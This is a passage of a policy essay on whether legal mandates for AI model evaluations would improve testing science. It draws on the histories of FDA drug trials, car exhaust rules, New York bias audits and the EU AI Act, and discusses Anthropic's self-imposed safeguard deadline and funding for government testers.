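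Checks after release caught Volkswagen. Regulators could similarly buy access to a model as ordinary customers and compare its behaviour with what the developer submitted. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit's conclusions should lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for example because the developer has changed the model. Checks after release suit harms that build up gradually, but they are a poor substitute for testing beforehand if one misuse could be catastrophic or if the developer has published the weights.

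### Whether better tests would be harder to game

The financial incentive is similar in all these cases. If $G$ is what a company gains by gaming a test, $q$ the chance that someone finds out and $F$ what the company loses if they do, gaming pays when

$$G > qF.$$

In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties alone, but for years it had little reason to expect discovery. In New York, the maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and *Null Compliance* points out that a discrimination case could cost an employer much more. An employer with a bad ratio could therefore find it cheaper to stay silent than to obey the law.

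A more mature test mainly raises $q$. Once the West Virginia researchers had measured the Volkswagens on the road, other people could repeat the work, and the company eventually ran out of explanations. Bias in the judgements Karnofsky describes is much harder to expose. If the evidence can't establish whether a model is dangerous, a second team may be no better able to tell a biased finding from an honest one. The same problem limits how far the Gujarat result applies to AI, because the people rechecking the auditors there could measure a chimney's emissions with an instrument.

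A mature measure doesn't prevent gaming by itself. The impact ratio is simple arithmetic, and the four-fifths rule dates from the 1970s. New York's audits failed because of who decided whether to do one, what data the audits could use and how carefully the city checked, and more research into measurement wouldn't fix those problems.

The other influence is $G$, which depends more on the legal consequence than on the quality of the test. A developer gains little by manipulating a report that can't delay its product, so a duty to publish is more likely to be reduced to paperwork than gamed. A release gate could cost the same developer months of sales, so the developer would have the most to gain from manipulating the result in the case where the test is also least able to prove manipulation. Anthropic's experience suggests that a smaller demand can produce better behaviour. Karnofsky credits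 the same policy with making the company build filters that resist attempts to get dangerous biological and chemical information, and he doubts it would otherwise have built them as well. That target was difficult, but the company could reach it without stopping work on its models.

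## Do mandates improve the science of measurement?

Supporters of binding tests expect them to create demand for better measurement. New York's bias audits suggest that legal requirements can also create demand for the cheapest audit the rules allow. Drug trials and car exhaust tests have been compulsory for much longer and have improved a great deal, though some of the improvement would probably have come without a law.

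### Drug trials before 1962

Researchers knew how to test a drug properly years before American law required it. In 1948 the British statistician A. Bradford Hill published a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis. Britain couldn't afford enough of the drug for everyone, so his team chose recipients at random, which stopped doctors from picking healthier patients. Hill and his North American colleagues then worked out general rules for drug trials, including random groups, fixed doses, and not letting patients or doctors know who was getting the real drug.

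Drug companies rarely followed these rules. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history published by the FDA, cites a 1951 estimate that 45% of clinical trials had no control group. A 1938 law required companies to show that a drug was safe but didn't specify a test. If the FDA didn't respond within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug, much as the American AI Security Act would let developers release a model after an unfinished review. A former FDA chief counsel recalled that a company's physician would give a doctor some samples, and the doctor would write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and they had all got along fine.

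Letters like these are weak evidence because many patients improve whatever they take. Freis (1970), in *Cardiovascular Drugs*, describes a trial of drugs for angina, a chest pain caused by heart disease, in which half the patients on a dummy pill reported fewer attacks. At that rate, a doctor who gave a useless drug to eight patients would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least four improve.

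### What the 1962 law required

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-781* (1962) required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Congress passed it after thalidomide, a sleeping pill sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The law demands "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. It also ended the 60-day rule, so a company could sell a new drug only after the FDA had approved it.

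Congress didn't define "adequate" or "well-controlled". Witnesses had told it that a well-controlled study needed at least a control group, random assignment and precautions against bias, but the law left the details to experts. Junod reports that the industry agreed to the phrase without grasping its importance, while a government lawyer saw immediately that "adequate" gave officials a great deal of power. The EU's AI Act similarly requires state-of-the-art evaluations without naming any.

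The FDA took eight years to write the definition. Its staff worried that helping to design a company's trial would make them less neutral when they judged the results, so companies learned the requirements mostly from letters rejecting their applications. Junod adds that researchers at the National Institutes of Health and the Veterans Administration knew more about running good trials than the FDA did.

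The FDA learned largely by reading bad studies. The law also covered drugs that the agency had approved since 1938 on safety alone, and in April 1966 the National Research Council began checking whether they worked. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Drug Efficacy Study*, the review covered 3,000 to 4,000 drugs. Thirty panels of outside experts carried it out.

Freis chaired one of the two panels on heart and blood-pressure drugs, which covered about 300 products. For several types of drug, the panels found no well-designed controlled trials and had to rely on published reports and their own clinical experience. For others, such as diuretics and the heart drug digitalis, the evidence was good or excellent, which Freis took as proof that companies could test drugs properly when they tried. His editorial also proposes a better trial for angina drugs. Several clinics would take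 part, because suitable patients were scarce, and all patients would first take placebos for several months to establish how often each of them normally had attacks.

Courts blocked the FDA's first attempts to remove drugs that the panels had judged ineffective, and the agency faced a formal hearing for every product. It responded with regulations, completed in 1970, that finally defined a well-controlled study and ruled out uncontrolled ones as evidence that a drug worked. A company could get a hearing only if it had positive results from at least two trials. The courts upheld this approach, and by the end of 1971 no company had produced enough evidence for a hearing. The review took more than 20 years and removed more than 1,100 products from the market.

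Two trials give much more protection than one. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective in a single trial, it has a 0.25% chance of doing so in two independent trials. But a company that ran ten trials and showed the regulator only the best would have two positive results about 9% of the time:

$$1 - 0.95^{10} - 10 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{9} \approx 0.086.$$

The rule therefore protects patients only if the regulator also knows about the failures. Rules from 1963 required companies to submit their plans to the FDA before testing a drug on people, which made failed trials much harder to hide.

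The quality of trials kept improving after 1970, often because FDA reviewers caught a particular trick or mistake. Bren, in an article for the agency, gives several examples:

- A company tested a painkiller that didn't work for the whole group, then searched the data until it found a subgroup that seemed to benefit. In the next trial a different subgroup seemed to benefit. Companies now have to say in advance how they will judge success.
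- In a 1980 trial of about 1,600 people, the drug Anturane appeared to prevent sudden death after a heart attack. The published reports did not disclose that the researchers had left out nine deaths, eight of them among people taking the drug. When the FDA included patients whom the company had excluded, the evidence of a benefit disappeared. Applications now have to account for everyone who entered a trial.
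- Researchers used to raise each patient's dose gradually, so the people who responded worst ended up on the highest doses and made those doses look less effective. In the early 1980s the FDA pressed companies to assign people to fixed doses at random, and regulators in Europe and Japan agreed to the principle in 1993.

### What would have happened without the drug law

Much of this praise comes from people at the FDA, who have a reason to give the agency credit. Robert Temple, a senior official who joined in 1972, says the requirement for well-controlled studies "changed all of medical science". He also recalls that companies were still submitting trials without a written plan in the early 1970s, about ten years after the law passed.

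Controlled trials were already spreading by 1962. *The Impact of Randomized Clinical Trials*, a report by OTA, the office that advised Congress on technology, dates their first use in chronic disease to the late 1950s, when researchers compared treatments for leukaemia. Carpenter and Ezell write that the FDA took much of its approach to phased testing from cancer research, especially at the National Cancer Institute. Research doctors would probably have kept improving their methods even if Congress had done nothing.

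Surgery gives a rough idea of how fast randomised trials might have spread without a legal mandate, because the FDA doesn't approve operations. OTA cites a search that found only 51 randomised trials related to neurosurgery published in English up to 1981, half of them since 1977. Surgery is harder to test than drugs, since surgeons know which operation they performed, so the law doesn't explain the whole difference in trials between the two fields.

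Good trials also didn't always change what doctors did. Doctors once prescribed the hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. OTA reports that six well-controlled trials had found it ineffective, but doctors gave more weight to seven uncontrolled or poorly controlled ones, and about 50,000 pregnant women a year took it. Researchers later found that it harmed some daughters exposed to it before birth. A regulator with power over approvals could have insisted on the better studies.

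West Germany's 1961 drug law only required manufacturers to notify the authorities of their products, according to *60 years of Cimicifuga racemosa medicinal products*, a review of research on a herbal remedy. A 1976 law required proof of effectiveness, and scientific societies then debated how to provide it. Randomised trials of many products followed in the 1980s. This sequence fits the demand argument, but by then German researchers could copy methods developed elsewhere.

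The law also had drawbacks. *The Drug Regulation Act*, a paper by the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites the economist Sam Peltzman's finding that the 1962 amendments cut the number of new drugs introduced each year by about 60%. That figure alone doesn't show how much patients lost, because some of the missing drugs wouldn't have worked.

The law probably made an existing method standard much sooner, and made one agency look at every company's mistakes. Legislators could do something similar for some AI dangers, since the trial of novices in a biology laboratory used random assignment, as Hill did.

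### Car exhaust and the moving deadline

The Clean Air Act of 1970 went further than the drug law, because it required emissions cuts that no production car could achieve. Carmakers had to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. In the 1950s, the engineer Eugène Houdry had developed a catalytic converter, which turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones, but the lead in petrol ruined it.

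There is some evidence that carmakers had been deliberately slow to develop pollution controls. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American companies and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to delay this work. The companies settled without admitting to a conspiracy.

After the D.C. Circuit rejected EPA's refusal to postpone the 1975 limits, the deadlines moved repeatedly:

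| Year | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | EPA | Postponed each set of limits by one year, with weaker interim limits |
| 1974 | Congress | Postponed the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to 1977 models and the nitrogen oxide limit to 1978 |
| 1975 | EPA | Postponed the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to 1978 |
| 1977 | Congress | Set 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile |

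Despite the postponements, the interim limits were strict enough that most new American cars had catalytic converters in 1975, and the government required petrol stations to supply unleaded fuel for them. A company that complained about a limit got more time, but it still had to meet the interim limit. Repeated extensions may have rewarded carmakers for saying the limits were impossible to meet, since Honda had shown in 1972 that one of its engines could meet the 1975 limits without a converter.

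It is hard to say what would have happened without the federal law. California had been regulating exhaust since the 1960s, and Japan adopted similar limits in the 1970s, so carmakers would still have faced pressure to adopt converters, though from other governments' mandates.

The Act had less effect on how laboratories measured exhaust, because they could collect the gas from the tailpipe and weigh the pollutants. The government was already replacing an older test, which measured only the concentration of each pollutant, with one that measured the total amount per mile. Measuring pollution in city air was harder, and the Act led EPA to discover that its official method for nitrogen dioxide was unreliable. EPA withdrew the method in 1973. Nitrogen dioxide levels turned out to be lower in many places than officials had thought, which weakened the case for the 90% cut in nitrogen oxides. Congress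 had put the cut in the statute, so only Congress could relax it, and it did not do so until 1977.

### Required tests that outlasted better ones

The laboratory test for new cars later became an obstacle. It used a driving schedule based on a trip through Los Angeles, with a top speed of about 57 miles per hour and gentle acceleration, partly because early rollers couldn't handle hard driving. Even after rollers improved and Americans were driving faster than the test, carmakers still had to design for the official schedule, so a car could pollute much more in conditions it left out. The test was run with the air conditioning off, and in 1995 General Motors agreed to pay $45 million to settle a federal case over Cadillacs that emitted extra carbon monoxide when it was on.

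In 1990 Congress ordered EPA to review the test. In 1996 the agency added tests with high speeds, hard acceleration and air conditioning, which carmakers began to apply to 2000 models. By then, the required test had left out hard driving for almost 30 years. Keeping the old schedule unchanged did let regulators compare a 1975 car with a 1995 one, and EPA preserved that advantage by adding the new tests to the old one instead of replacing it.

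Drug regulation may have a similar problem. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that the laws of 1938 and 1962 locked researchers into testing drugs on animals. It points out that thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, so tests on them would have missed the danger that led to the 1962 law. The argument is polemical, and Junod notes that the 1962 law itself didn't require animal studies. But FDA rules required preclinical tests before human trials, and by the 1970s drugs for long-term use generally needed lifetime tests in two animal species. In 2022 Congress amended the statute to make clear that companies could use other methods.

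If the animal tests did outlast their usefulness, agency practice deserves much of the blame. That weakens the common reassurance that tests will stay up to date if AI laws leave the choice of test to officials. Officials and companies also get used to a test, and a company that has already paid for the standard package takes a risk if it tries something new.

### Europe's missing standards

The EU has tried writing the duty first and the technical standards afterwards. Its AI Act became law in 2024 and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Companies are meant to show that they comply with the Act, mainly by following harmonised standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to write these by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The duties were due to begin in August 2026,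 when companies would have had to comply without most of the standards that were supposed to explain how.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI built into already regulated products, such as medical devices.

People who want the measurement science settled first can fairly cite this as a case where a legal deadline didn't produce it on time. The demand argument still has some merit here, because the request led experts from many countries to start writing standards for accuracy, robustness and risk management that few companies would have paid for on their own. But a hiring company can't use a draft standard to determine whether its software is accurate enough. The standards also had to cover very different products, and the people writing them had to agree.

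The consequences of missing a deadline probably matter more than the deadline. After 1962, a drug company that lacked good evidence couldn't get a new product approved, even though the FDA hadn't yet defined good evidence. Under the EU's high-risk rules, the duty was postponed when the standards were late. That was fairer to companies, which couldn't know what the law would require, but it gave those that disliked the duty no reason to hurry the standards. The FRONTIER Act creates a similar incentive, since its duty to hire a verifier starts only after the government licenses one.

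### Europe's duties on general-purpose models

Under the same law, the duties for general-purpose models didn't depend on completed standards. They began on 2 August 2025, shortly after independent experts had finished the Code of Practice. The experts wrote the Code in less than a year because it didn't have to go through the standards bodies.

The duties have created some demand for evaluation. In 2025 the AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for help in checking the riskiest models. The work covered the four risks that the Code singles out (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation), as well as wider social risks and software for testing agents. The Office has also been hiring technical staff. The law plausibly caused both the contracts and the hiring, because the Office needs the tests to do its job, but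 neither shows that the tests have become more valid.

The AI Office's powers to demand information, test models itself and impose fines began only in August 2026, so for the first year it could not use them to enforce developers' legal duty. The four months of enforcement up to early December 2026 are too few to show whether official requests have improved developers' methods. The drug case suggests watching over the next few years whether the Office rejects any evaluations as inadequate, and whether it publishes its reasons so that other developers can learn from them.

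### A deadline Anthropic set itself

Anthropic's old safety policy is the best-documented AI example of a deadline that worked. It required the company's filters against weapons-related requests to be ready by the time a model crossed the danger threshold, and Karnofsky credits the policy with the filters' strength.

He describes two effects of the policy. It made the research problem urgent, and it helped people coordinate. The filters had to work inside Anthropic's products without making them too slow or expensive, keep up with changes to those products, and run on other companies' platforms that sell access to its models. Someone also had to decide which customers could have an exemption. Many of the people needed for this work were busy with something else, and the public commitment gave them a reason to prioritize it.

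The written record also helped. When Anthropic switched on the safeguards in 2025, it published a report explaining why it considered them good enough. Staff who later wanted to weaken a filter often had to consider how to explain the change in the next report.

Karnofsky thinks a deadline works when the goal is ambitious, achievable and clearly worth pursuing. He thought Anthropic's next targets, such as stopping state-backed hackers from stealing its models, were out of reach. The urgency disappeared, and the choice seemed to be between desperate projects and gradual improvements. He compares this to a runner who runs faster when she tries to beat her own record than the world record.

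Nobody can know what Anthropic would have done without the promise, and Karnofsky isn't sure that the filters deserved all the attention they got. The example is also more about safeguards than measurement. Its closest link to measurement is the biology laboratory trial, which the threshold gave Anthropic a reason to support.

### Progress without a mandate

Much of what is known about measuring frontier models came from work that no law required. The UK's AI Security Institute built the testing software Inspect and released it for free. METR's time-horizon tests, Epoch AI's benchmarks and NIST's guidance were also voluntary.

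This record is a serious problem for a strong version of the demand argument, in which nobody funds better tests until the law requires them, because governments and donors funded quite a lot of them. It is less of a problem for the narrower claim of Casper and colleagues that companies control evidence outsiders need, because the independent testers depended on developers for access. Some developers may also have cooperated in the hope of avoiding a law, which would make the possibility of a mandate part of the cause.

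By July 2026, independent testers were struggling to keep up. Axios reports that, besides facing short deadlines and usage limits, testing groups often had to share a single connection to a model, and the computing for larger tests was becoming too expensive. Chris Canal of EquiStamp needed unpublished software flaws for his test, and would have had to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments for them. One developer told him that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead, but that would not be a safe test.

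The law could help more with some of these shortages than others. A legal right of access would give testers more time with a model and a better connection to it. It would not create more experts, and if every developer had to hire evaluators at once, companies and governments would compete for the same few people. The FDA partly avoided this problem by using thirty expert panels from the National Research Council, but medicine already had many specialists who didn't work for drug companies.

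Government testers also need money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. That would pay for about five trials like the one in the biology laboratory, with nothing left for other work. A House committee approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

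### When mandates helped

When mandates have improved measurement, a sound method usually already existed. Drug regulators had Hill's trials, exhaust laboratories could weigh pollutants, and NHTSA replaced its faulty crash-test dummy within about a year because General Motors had already developed a better one. Mandates are therefore most likely to help with tests of hacking ability, where testers can use real software. They could also make trials with novices routine in biology, although each trial is slow. Nobody has a valid test for loss of control, and the EU's high-risk rules suggest that a law requiring one would likely be postponed.

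It also helped when an official had to read the evidence and could reject it. The FDA learned what was wrong with companies' trials because companies needed its approval. New York's agency received complaints but didn't have to approve any audits, and when it checked some, it missed most of the problems. A regulator may not need a pass mark to review evidence this way. It could reject a study because it was too small, or because the testers had used a model that still refused their requests, and make the developer repeat the work.

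The cases support different conclusions about how hard to push. Carmakers got several extensions but still fitted converters because they had to meet interim limits. Anthropic made progress on a target within its reach but little on one that wasn't. A legislature that can't tell in advance whether a target is achievable could require yearly improvements, such as larger studies or more outside access, and delay only the hardest requirement if it proves impossible.

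Finally, somebody has to be responsible for replacing the test. Congress had to order EPA to reconsider the driving schedule about two decades after it came into use. AI tests have become obsolete in 6 to 18 months, so a review every few years would often come too late. The FRONTIER Act's annual review is closer to the right pace, but it only works if the agency has the staff to run new tests alongside the old ones and see which is better.
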